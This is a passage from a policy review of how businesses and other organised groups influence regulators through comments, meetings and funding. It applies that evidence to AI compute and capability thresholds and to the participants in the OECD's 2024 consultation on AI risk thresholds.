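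Firms agreed with the SEC's draft 64% of the time and retail investors 39%. The researchers then compared answers to the same question:

| Compared with the average letter writer | Firms | Retail investors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the draft | 7.9 points higher | 7.1 points lower |
| Agreement with the outcome when the SEC adopted the provision | 1.2 points higher | Slightly lower |
| Agreement with the outcome when the SEC dropped the provision | 8.8 points lower | About 7 points higher |

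Downing and colleagues think that procedure explains the last row. Heavy rewriting is slow and legally risky, so the SEC may find it easier to abandon a provision when commenters object strongly. However, some of the pattern arises because anyone who opposes a draft counts as being on the winning side when the SEC drops it. Retail investors opposed drafts more often than firms did, so they would land on that side more often, even though their letters may not have caused the SEC to drop anything.

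Other results fit the idea of a limited veto. When at least 80% of retail investors took the same position, the SEC was more likely to have dropped the provision. Agreement among firms was associated with adoption. When most firms and most retail investors disagreed with each other, retail investors were 4.4 percentage points less likely to see their view in the outcome. Experts often didn't see their view in the outcome either, even though the SEC cited them far more than one would expect from their success rate.

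A veto is of little use to someone who wants a stricter AI threshold. If an agency proposes that developers report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a campaigner would prefer 10^25, blocking the proposal leaves no threshold at all. A veto would be more useful to a developer that wants no rule, or to members of the public who oppose relaxing an existing one.

### What mass comment campaigns achieve

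A few groups run most of the mass comment campaigns. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord found that 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of public comments, and that most of them belonged to the same public interest coalitions.

Mass comment campaigns seem to achieve little. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes a study by Prasad, Steven Balla and other colleagues of about 1,000 campaigns on 21 EPA rules from 2012 to 2016. Environmental groups sponsored 411 campaigns, and farming, energy and other industries sponsored 198. The median campaign produced 408 letters, and a typical letter was 223 words long.

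The team compared 720 campaigns with 417 separate comments from companies and other organisations. They looked at five features of each rule: the businesses and substances it covered, its aims, when it took effect and what monitoring it required. Organisations' requests matched the EPA's changes 42% of the time, and campaigns' requests matched 26% of the time. The EPA acknowledged most campaigns, but on average it referred to an organisation's comment 14 times and to a campaign's letter three times.

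Judge-Lord objects to treating form letters and legal submissions as rivals, because the same group may use both for the same goal. The Sierra Club, a large environmental group, has lawyers who write detailed comments and a digital team that collects signatures. He therefore studied whole coalitions, and hand-coded a random sample of rules for whether each coalition got what it wanted. He still found little evidence that campaigns directly increased success. Campaigns did get members of Congress involved, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns, and legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

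Groups choose when to campaign, which makes these results hard to interpret. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* reports that campaigns by private interests were more strongly linked to success, but he expects such groups to campaign only when it is likely to help. If environmental groups also campaigned in fights they expected to lose, their campaigns would look less effective than they were.

Agencies also have a legal reason to discount identical letters. After several letter-writing campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a count of letters for and against could indicate public interest in a subject, but that it had to base its decision on the facts and the law. This is a sensible way to settle whether a test detects dangerous capabilities. It works less well for deciding how much danger people should have to accept, because the agency also needs to know their preferences.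 Ten thousand people who write that a one-in-a-million risk is too high have told the agency something relevant, even if they attach no data.

### Drafting with the comments in mind

All of these studies start from the published draft, and officials can guess what commenters will say before they publish it. Suppose an agency wants developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. It could propose 10^25, wait for developers to complain and then settle on 10^26. A researcher would record a victory for the developers, although the agency got the threshold it wanted. Shapiro raises this possibility and calls it over-proposing.

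Suppose the agency wants a threshold of 10^25 but proposes 10^26 because it expects developers to sue. Nobody needs to object, the final rule matches the draft, and the researcher records no influence, even though the prospect of a lawsuit raised the threshold tenfold. The SEC results might partly reflect such anticipation, since firms had their clearest advantage in the draft. Private lobbying before publication could produce the same pattern, and so could agreement between the SEC and the firms.

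Over-proposing makes business look too influential in these studies, and anticipation makes it look too weak. No researcher knows which is more common, so the published estimates can't easily be corrected. However, officials and companies don't predict each other perfectly. In Brian Libgober's mathematical model of rulemaking, organisations comment to win changes and know how far an agency favours each side. Judge-Lord, in *Formalizing the Theory*, points out that under those assumptions every rule that attracts comments should change, because nobody would write a losing comment. Since some of these rules don't change, he infers that commenters are often unsure or wrong about what an agency will accept. Comments can therefore still have an effect after the draft appears.

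### Better arguments or better-paid ones

Business comments might succeed because they are more useful. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) separates quality from power by studying comments from members of Congress on SEC rules between 2010 and 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to their less powerful colleagues, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations, and Love's results suggest that many citations lead to no change in the rule.

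Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. But citations are only one kind of evidence. A developer that reports how long a safety test took, or what it cost, may have nothing to cite and still give the agency information that no university has.

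The merit of a comment is also hard to separate from the wealth of whoever submitted it. In the study of the Dodd-Frank banking rules, wealthier companies were more likely to see their wording in the final rule, and technical and legal sophistication accounted for much of that link. Officials who accept a good legal argument are doing their job, even if a bank paid for it, but they never see the equally good argument that a poorer group could not afford to write.

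Even the labels "business" and "non-business" can mislead. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) traced grants from companies to non-profits that also took part in US rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. The grants are legal but hard to trace, so officials may think they are hearing from two independent sources when one is funding the other. A researcher who counted such a non-profit as independent would underestimate the influence of business.

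### Why agreement is not proof of capture

Even if businesses' comments cause them to get more of what they ask for, that would not prove capture. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that generations of researchers have treated a correlation between regulators' decisions and the industry's wishes as proof. The industry and the public may want the same thing, such as a clear definition of a reportable incident. Officials may also have good reasons to give weight to what a firm says, for example because a rule could put it out of business.

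In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that such a commission would come round more and more to the railways' view as it got older. The letter shows only what Olney expected to happen, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that the railways captured their regulator.

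Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for proving capture. A critic must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, then show that policy shifted away from that interest. The critic must also show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Research on comments can help trace the shift and the industry's part in it, but it rarely offers an account of the public interest. Downing and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not prove capture.

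For an AI threshold, such an account would have to cover how much extra risk the public would accept in return for faster or cheaper AI. Comments on a rule can't establish that. People on the losing side may allege capture anyway. Yackee argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* that interest groups apply the label more readily when they have lost.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when an industry has made a rule less useful but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and they suspect this is fairly common. A threshold with an exemption that favors developers might fit that description, in which case the sensible response would be to remove the exemption and keep the threshold.

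### What remains of the case for bias

The case that officials favour business comments over equally good comments from others is fairly weak. The best evidence for it is Yackee and Yackee's study of low-profile rules in the 1990s. Shapiro found no clear preference for looser rules, and firms' advantage at the SEC had nearly disappeared in the provisions it adopted. The case that the number of comments matters little is stronger. Shapiro, the EPA campaign study and Judge-Lord reached that conclusion by three different methods.

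Business can win far more changes than other groups even if officials treat all comments equally. Shapiro cites the study of toxic air pollution rules by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in which changes were four times as likely to favour business as other parties. Industry had also sent 81% of the comments, a little over four times as many as everyone else combined. The EPA could have produced roughly the same fourfold difference by giving each comment the same chance of success. For example, if it had accepted 40% of requests from every group, industry would have won about 32 changes from 81 requests, and public interest groups would have won one or two from four.

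## How much influence is exercised outside the written comments?

Written comments come late in US rulemaking. By the time an agency publishes a draft, its staff have usually decided what kind of rule to write, and companies and campaigners can talk to them while they decide. White House officials also review most of the important rules and hold their own meetings with outside groups.

| Stage | What outsiders can do | What the public can see |
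|---|---|---|
| Staff plan and draft the rule | Meet the staff, send them studies | Often very little, though some agencies publish logs |
| White House reviews the draft | Meet White House officials | A log of the meetings |
| Agency publishes the draft | Send comments, meet the staff | The comments, and sometimes a log of meetings |
| White House reviews the final version | Meet White House officials | A log of the meetings |
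| Agency publishes the final rule | Sue | The court record |

### Before the draft appears

Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied *ex parte* (off-the-record) lobbying at seven federal agencies before they published a proposal, using government documents and a telephone survey of interested parties. Lobbyists at this stage may want to shape the draft or keep a subject off the agency's agenda. Yackee found that they sometimes change the content of rules. Successful blocking is harder to detect because there is no proposed rule to study.

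Some agencies have promised to be more open. In 1983 William Ruckelshaus, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said it would operate "in a fishbowl", and a later head of the agency, Lisa Jackson, renewed the promise. Murphy (2012), in *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*, presents openness before a proposed rule is published as a way to give public interest groups a larger role.

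The debit card rule under the Dodd-Frank Act shows how much staff can settle before anyone comments. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) describes several ways it could have done so, such as writing standards for the card networks to apply themselves. The staff, who had already surveyed 131 banks about their costs, chose a fixed cap of 12 cents per payment, which was the median in the survey.

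Several of the Federal Reserve's governors were uneasy about the proposal, and one asked why the staff had put them "in the price-setting business". The proposal then drew about 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate. Under this pressure, the staff raised the cap to about 21 cents, the 80th percentile of costs in the same survey, but kept the same type of rule.

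An agency that sets an AI threshold similarly decides early on whether to measure compute, capability or risk. Once its staff have spent a year working out how to count FLOP, a comment may persuade them to raise or lower the threshold, but they are much less likely to start again with one based on the probability of harm.

### What a meeting is worth to a bank

Libgober used share prices to study the value of meetings, which leave little text to compare with a rule. His method, an event study, measures how news changes a company's share price. If investors expect a strict rule and the Federal Reserve publishes a mild one, shares in the affected banks should rise within minutes, and the size of the rise is an estimate of what the surprise is worth.

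Libgober tracked prices minute by minute around the announcement of 52 proposed rules and 37 final rules under Dodd-Frank. Some shares jump about more than others, so he divided each price change by the amount that the share would normally move in the same time:

standardised return = (price after *t* minutes − price at the announcement) / (σ × √*t*)

Here σ is the share's usual movement in one minute. If a share usually moves by 2 cents a minute, it would normally move by about 11 cents over 30 minutes, so a rise of 5.5 cents would be a standardised return of 0.5.

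After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published logs of its meetings, which was unusual, and these show which companies met its staff. Listed companies used meetings at least as much as written comments. Counting each company separately, they had 614 meetings while the staff were drafting rules and 643 during comment periods, and they sent 736 comments.

Shares of companies that had met the staff before a proposal rose by about half a standard deviation in the half hour after it came out. Libgober compared each company with its most similar competitor that had not taken part, matching them on size, political spending and the number of lawyers in senior positions. The competitors' shares rose by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had held meetings.

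Comments looked less valuable. After a final rule came out, shares in companies that had commented did almost exactly as well as shares in their closest competitors that had not. They did better than shares in the wider group of competitors, but the difference was clear only towards the end of the three hours Libgober studied.

The companies that met the staff may have been better run or better prepared for regulation. Libgober checked this against rules on which the same companies had not lobbied, and found that their shares did no better than those of inactive competitors. He also read the first three requests in each of 215 comments from listed companies. About three-quarters of the comments won at least a partial concession, and those companies' shares did better in the hour after the announcement than shares in companies that got nothing. The prices therefore seem to reflect real changes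 in the rules.

The meetings may not have caused the gains, since companies may ask for meetings when they already expect good news. The evidence could also understate the effect of lobbying, because a concession that one company wins often helps its rivals. For example, PayPal and American Express escaped the debit card rule because the Federal Reserve decided that their systems were not debit card networks. LevelUp, a smaller company with a similar business, also escaped the rule. If PayPal's lobbying helped LevelUp, comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the lobbying had no effect.

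The comparison of meetings with comments also mixes timing with format, because Libgober measured the value of early meetings when the proposal came out and the value of comments when the final rule did. The advantage of meetings may come more from being early than from being face to face. Libgober attributes it partly to timing, since staff have the most freedom early on, and partly to meetings reaching the people who make the decisions. The official who led the debit card team attended more than half of the meetings held while her staff were drafting the rule. Comments arrive after the main choices have been made, and junior lawyers often sort and summarise them.

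Anyone can send a comment, but officials decide whom to meet. According to earlier research that Libgober cites, large banks had far more meetings on the Dodd-Frank rules than small banks did, and public interest groups had even fewer.

### Lobbying the White House

Since 1981 the president's Office of Management and Budget has reviewed important rules before agencies can issue them. It cannot formally order changes, but agencies usually make the ones it suggests. Critics in the 1980s complained that businesses used private meetings there to weaken rules, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered the office to log its meetings with outsiders.

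*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) looked at 1,526 final rules that the White House Office of Management and Budget reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups lobbied the office about only 126 of them, or 8.3%. For 119 of those 126, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism software to compare the version the agency sent for review with the version it later published. The median difference was 11%, on a scale from 0% (identical) to 100% (completely different) that ignored changes in punctuation and order.

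Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied, by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional group. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change. They found no statistically significant effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups.

This last result gives little reason to think that White House officials ignore public interest groups when they come alone. The estimate for those groups was actually larger, at about 5 points per meeting, but so uncertain that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 11. Public interest groups lobbied without industry present in only a handful of cases, as Haeder and Yackee explain in *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. Across a larger set of 315 proposed rules and nearly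 800 meetings, industry groups and the law and lobbying firms often associated with them made up almost two-thirds of those attending.

The software also measured only how much the text changed, not in which direction. In one of Haeder and Yackee's examples, a company lobbied to delay a rule affecting an asthma drug, and the final version gave it an extra year. In another, the main lobbyist was a union of administrative law judges, who decide social security cases. Its members had objected to limits on their discretion, and the final rule dropped a minimum number of cases per year and turned a compulsory scheduling programme into a three-year pilot. Haeder and Yackee describe their results as an association that may or may not be causal. They also didn't measure how much rules changed when nobody lobbied on them, so they can't say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

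### Interviews and news reports on AI policy

Researchers who study AI developers have mostly had to rely on interviews and news reports, which are weaker evidence than meeting logs and share prices. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

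The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
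| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. One mentioned attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that they would cover fewer models. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had.

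The counts show what a small group of informed outsiders believed in early 2024. They do not measure how much each channel changed policy, and the list may have prompted interviewees to mention channels they would not otherwise have thought of. The interviewees also disagreed about what AI regulation should achieve, naming 14 different goals, so a policy that one saw as capture might have looked to another like sensible support for innovation.

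In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from their own collection and sampled the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters reports from the periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles.

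The total is a poor measure of how often capture happens, because the list includes ordinary political activity such as complaining publicly about unfair rules. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

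The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. People moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers chose stories about regulation and influence, so the higher figures in their collection are unsurprising. The low Reuters figures don't show that lobbying is rare, since private meetings seldom make the news.

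Official records give a better idea of scale. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

### Company frameworks as first drafts

Developers can influence a public threshold by writing their own version first. When officials started to discuss thresholds for AI, the most detailed examples were the developers' safety frameworks, in which a company says what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 "essentially set the agenda for regulation".

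Borrowing from these documents saves officials time, and the ideas in them may be good. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation is often beneficial. But officials also inherit whatever the documents omit. Most developers' thresholds don't state a likelihood of harm, so a regulator who starts from one can spend months debating which capabilities to list without ever asking how much risk is acceptable.

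Companies also have a commercial reason to offer a template. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up. If so, a developer could sincerely support regulation and still steer it towards what it already does.

Developers also help to decide which questions seem important. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach describes how accounts of AI's past and future were used to argue for some forms of regulation and against others. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with an army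 about its own statistics, where the army knows more and can always produce more figures. In the EU, model providers also had their own workshops while experts were drafting the code of practice.

The frameworks' influence is hard to judge. Wei and colleagues recorded opinions about the frameworks but did not trace the frameworks' wording into any law. A public threshold may also resemble a company's because both are based on the same research, or because there are only so many ways to describe a dangerous capability.

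### Control of test results

A regulator can't set a sensible capability threshold without knowing what current models can do and how well safeguards work. Developers have much of this information and can choose how much to share. Wei's interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicised examples of responsible use while saying little about their training data. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn for help to dominant companies that have an interest in the answer.

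Suppose a regulator plans to require extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice substantial help with making a pathogen. A developer has run ten tests on its model, which gave little help in eight and a lot in two. If the developer reports only the eight, the regulator may decide that the threshold is too strict for such models. Every result the regulator received would be accurate, and a consultation would be unlikely to reveal the omission because other respondents would not know about the missing tests.

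A company may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to lobbying. According to a note on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, companies are in many ways best placed to record such incidents. They rarely share these records, because a record of harm can help someone sue. Regulators lose the information whatever the motive, so requiring companies to report incidents would help more than appealing to their good faith.

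If developers share their most useful information privately, the citations that Tran and colleagues counted in public comments on AI will understate how much officials rely on businesses.

### Paying other people to speak

The best evidence that companies influence policy by funding others comes from outside AI. Bertrand and colleagues studied what non-profits did after receiving money from a company's foundation. After a recent grant, a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth. This is a relative increase, so if one non-profit in a hundred would otherwise have commented, fewer than two in a hundred would do so after a grant.

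The non-profit's comment also tended to resemble the company's. Bertrand and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment when recent grantees had commented too. The agency may have given the argument more weight because several groups made it, but a similar discussion does not prove that the company got the rule it wanted.

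A company might simply give money to groups that already agree with it. The researchers accounted for the similar interests that donors and non-profits often have, and still found a large effect. But a grant can make a difference without changing anyone's mind, for example by paying for the staff time needed to write a comment. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of US corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. The public cannot easily see this giving, which is equal to about 35% of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

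AI developers can also offer academics computing power, which research on large models needs in greater amounts than most universities can afford. Industry's influence on academia came up in ten of Wei's 17 interviews. One researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A large share had. Such ties don't show that companies bought anyone's conclusions. A former congressional staff member pointed out that companies can simply support people who sincerely share their views. That support would still make those views much easier to hear than other sincere opinions.

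### Threats not to cooperate

A developer can also warn a government that it will lose early access to a new model or investment in a data centre if it sets a strict threshold. Governments are most vulnerable to such threats when cooperation is voluntary. A government that needs developers' permission to test models before release has no legal way to respond if one of them stops allowing it.

There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. Wei and colleagues did not discuss private threats because they thought them less relevant in the United States. Birhane and colleagues include "economic coercion of government" among their 27 mechanisms, and cite research on technology companies that withheld services from places whose rules they disliked. But they had trouble deciding what counted. When the French developer Mistral formed a partnership with a German defence company, reportedly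 to build closer ties with the German government, the team's two readers disagreed about whether this was economic coercion. The team then limited the category to explicit threats and dropped the example.

Under that definition, a government that softens a rule because it fears losing investment counts only if a company has made an explicit threat. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. A developer that carried out a threat to leave a large market would lose its customers there. Smaller countries have less protection, because a developer could leave without losing much revenue.

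### Expertise and rivalry among developers

Officials would set worse thresholds if they refused to speak to developers, because they need to be told how long a safety test takes, whether a safeguard can be removed and what the next generation of models may be able to do. Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential and warn against treating all influence as regulatory capture.

However, useful information is often mixed with self-interest. One of Wei's interviewees remembered a congressional hearing at which former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress real expertise, along with points that suited their new employer. An official who already knows the subject can separate the two, which is why Wei and colleagues strongly emphasize building technical expertise inside government.

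Developers also compete with one another, which can help regulators. Visa and Mastercard wanted the Federal Reserve to apply its debit card rule to PayPal and American Express, which wanted to stay out, so officials heard the case against each request. AI developers have similar reasons to disagree, for instance over exemptions for open-source models, so industry influence on AI policy is less uniform than one would infer from a count of lobbyists.

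Rivalry between companies protects the public less when they all want the same thing. Two developers may argue about whether to count the compute used for fine-tuning, while both would prefer a higher threshold. They may also settle their differences before speaking to officials. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that an apparent consensus in the industry was "by far the biggest channel of influence", and others said the largest companies often have the most control over what trade associations say.

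### Other organised interests

Organised groups other than developers also have an interest in AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many professions and industries that AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, media companies and healthcare. Some might ask for strict limits to protect their income and describe the limits as safety measures. The paper adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, which agrees with what most of Wei's interviewees said.

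Groups that campaign for safer or more accountable AI also have wealthy backers. Both of the main studies of industry influence came from organisations with such backers. Wei and colleagues did their interviews within a centre at RAND, a large American research organisation, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. The Dublin laboratory where Birhane works receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and other philanthropic funders. This funding is no reason to dismiss their findings, but if company grants are relevant when judging a non-profit's comment, foundation grants are too.

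Safety groups have far fewer lobbyists than industry. Industry hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in Washington in 2023, so even if safety groups had hired all the rest, they would have had only 15%. But these figures may understate the influence of a well-funded group with a few respected experts, especially on a new subject where officials have few other people to ask. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, so their interviews can't show how it compares with that of safety groups.

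Safety groups can correct an imbalance by finding errors in a developer's evidence or by asking for a stricter threshold when nobody else does, but they don't necessarily represent the public's risk tolerance. A foundation's donors may worry more about a catastrophe than most people do, or care less about getting cheaper services and faster medical research. If a regulator sets a threshold halfway between what developers want and what safety groups want, it balances two organised minorities without finding out how much risk everyone else would accept.

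## Who answered the OECD's consultation on AI thresholds?

In the second half of 2024 the OECD held a consultation on AI thresholds on its website, which drew about 45 people and organisations. It also invited 379 experts to take a survey, and 166 did. The published list of consultation participants rarely gives their employers, but those whose employers are known include more AI researchers and policy specialists than business people.

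### How people heard about it

The consultation grew out of a June 2024 meeting of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which has more than 65 specialists. One member proposed surveying outside experts on thresholds. This member particularly wanted to hear from academics and civil society, because governments and others already consulted the private sector regularly, according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the meeting. On the group's web page, the OECD explains that the group had said from the start that it would hold public consultations "to ensure all voices are heard", since AI would affect everyone.

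The consultation opened on 26 July. OECD staff announced it in a blog post and promoted it by email and on LinkedIn, so the news probably reached mostly people who already followed the organisation's work on AI. To reply, participants had to log in with an account from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, or sign up with the comment service Disqus. The OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024) also encouraged participants to discuss the subject with one another on the page.

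The questions were probably a bigger obstacle than the log-in, which took a minute or two. The first two were about useful publications and compute thresholds, so someone who worried about AI but had never read about thresholds would have had little to say. The OECD extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October but received only about 45 replies.

### The names on the list

Schuett and colleagues, who analysed the replies, count 45 participants in their text but list 47 in an appendix. They don't explain the difference. It may arise because they mention one anonymous submission in the text but list two in the appendix, and because two of the people named signed the same letter.

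The list gives no employers. The survey's own list of respondents, the paper's references and documents from the organisations themselves are enough to place 12 of the 47 entries:

| Type of employer or organisation | Entries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 4 | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal and Mila), Lennart Heim (RAND), Melissa Hopkins (Johns Hopkins), Peter Slattery (MIT) |
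| Advocacy and policy groups | 3 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (French Center for AI Safety), Tereza Zoumpalova (The Future Society) |
| Companies that train AI models | 2 | Sara Hooker (Cohere), Francesca Rossi (IBM) |
| Other businesses and trade associations | 3 | Tom David (PRISM, which tests AI models), Brian Scarpelli and Kedharnath Sankararaman (the App Association) |
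| Not placed | 35 | Two anonymous, one obvious joke name, two first names only and 30 full names |

A web search would suggest an employer for many of the 30 full names, but some are so common that the guesses would often be wrong. The 12 are also not a fair sample of the 47, because people who publish papers and sign official comments are the easiest to trace. A retired teacher or freelance programmer who replied would almost certainly be among the other 35.

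The replies, however, suggest a specialist audience. Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources. Eleven participants named the same technical paper, by Koessler and colleagues, which had appeared only five weeks before the consultation opened. Eight named *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), and seven named a critique of compute thresholds by Sara Hooker. Heim and Hooker both took part in the consultation, and Jonas Schuett, who led the analysis of the replies, had co-written the paper named most often. The OECD's announcement linked to some academic work and may have steered a few people towards it, but few members of the general public would have been able to recommend a paper on the subject.

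Some participants answer government consultations as part of their jobs. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, lists its comments to the OECD on its website, dated the day of the deadline, alongside statements to the US Congress, California's privacy agency, the government of Lesotho and the UN General Assembly. Melissa Hopkins took part in another consultation the following March, when *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025) commented on draft US guidance. Francesca Rossi was one of the three chairs in whose name the OECD issued the invitation.

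### Why so few businesses wrote

Only five of the 12 traceable entries came from the business side, whereas in ordinary US rulemaking businesses usually send most of the comments from organisations. Only two of the five came from companies that train models. Other developers may be among the 35, but the list has no entry under the name of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

One likely reason is that little was at stake. Firms pay for long submissions when a rule could cost them a lot of money, but the OECD cannot impose a threshold and had not proposed one. Developers had little to gain from persuading the OECD in public, especially if, as the expert group's member said, officials were already asking companies for advice. Policy researchers had more reason to reply, since they studied thresholds and the OECD's work might spread their ideas.

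The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies, was the only business respondent to publish its submission in full. *Comments of ACT* is a letter of about a page that took little effort. It urges the OECD to follow two of the association's existing documents, a set of AI policy principles and a framework for sharing responsibility for AI in healthcare. The letter itself takes no position on where a threshold should lie or how much risk is acceptable.

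Businesses that did not take part could still reach the OECD indirectly through the reading list. Twelve of the recommended resources were industry reports, and participants also cited Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Schuett and colleagues do not record how much any one publication affected the replies.

### What the participants asked for

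The participants were divided over compute thresholds. Nineteen said that compute is a rough measure of a model's capabilities and so allows officials to act before a model is finished or released. Twenty-five objected that it is a poor measure of risk, and 14 said that any figure would soon be out of date. Three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, four strongly opposed them, and 26 wanted them only in combination with other kinds of threshold.

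Nineteen participants suggested capability thresholds, 14 suggested thresholds based on where a model is used and by how many people, and 13 suggested risk thresholds. One person objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to choose a threshold, and eight stressed public consultation. Several wanted a broad range of people involved so that industry could not capture the process.

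It is harder to tell from the results how cautious the participants were. Two analysts sorted the replies by topic, and the main topics they list are the merits of compute thresholds, the alternatives, how to set thresholds and what should happen when a model exceeds one. The list does not include how much risk people would accept, so a reply saying that a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe was too high would have no obvious place in the published results.

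### The experts in the survey

The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October, overlapping with the consultation. Replies to the open questions could therefore add to the survey's results but came too late to have much effect on its statements. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were researchers from outside it. The outside researchers were prominent. Half had at least 2,250 academic citations, and their employers included universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

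The organisers extended the deadline three times, and 44% of those invited took part. At the end, respondents could give their sector, country and gender:

| Sector | Share | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 25.9% | United States | 31.0% |
| Public sector | 24.1% | United Kingdom | 16.4% |
| Private sector | 21.6% | France | 13.8% |
| Civil society | 20.7% | Canada | 5.2% |
| Other | 7.7% | All others | 33.6% |

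The percentages match the 116 people who finished the survey, not all 166 who took part, so they represent about 25 private-sector respondents and 30 academics. Men made up 65% of the total and women 27%. The sectors are much more evenly balanced than in most studies of public comments because the organisers chose whom to invite. But two-thirds of the respondents lived in four rich countries, and only people known to the OECD or well known in AI research could take part.

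Only about a third of respondents let the organisers publish their names. Those named include employees of Google and IBM, four Microsoft employees who share one entry, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, and its business counterpart. Schuett and colleagues thank at least six of the named respondents for feedback or other support. Four names appear on both the survey's list and the consultation's, although the paper reports an overlap of three.

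### Who should set the threshold

Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 125 of them rated the statements on who should set thresholds and who should provide input:

| Who should set thresholds | Average | Who should provide input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
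| Governments alone | −0.42 | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 | AI companies | 1.12 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | | The public | 0.66 |

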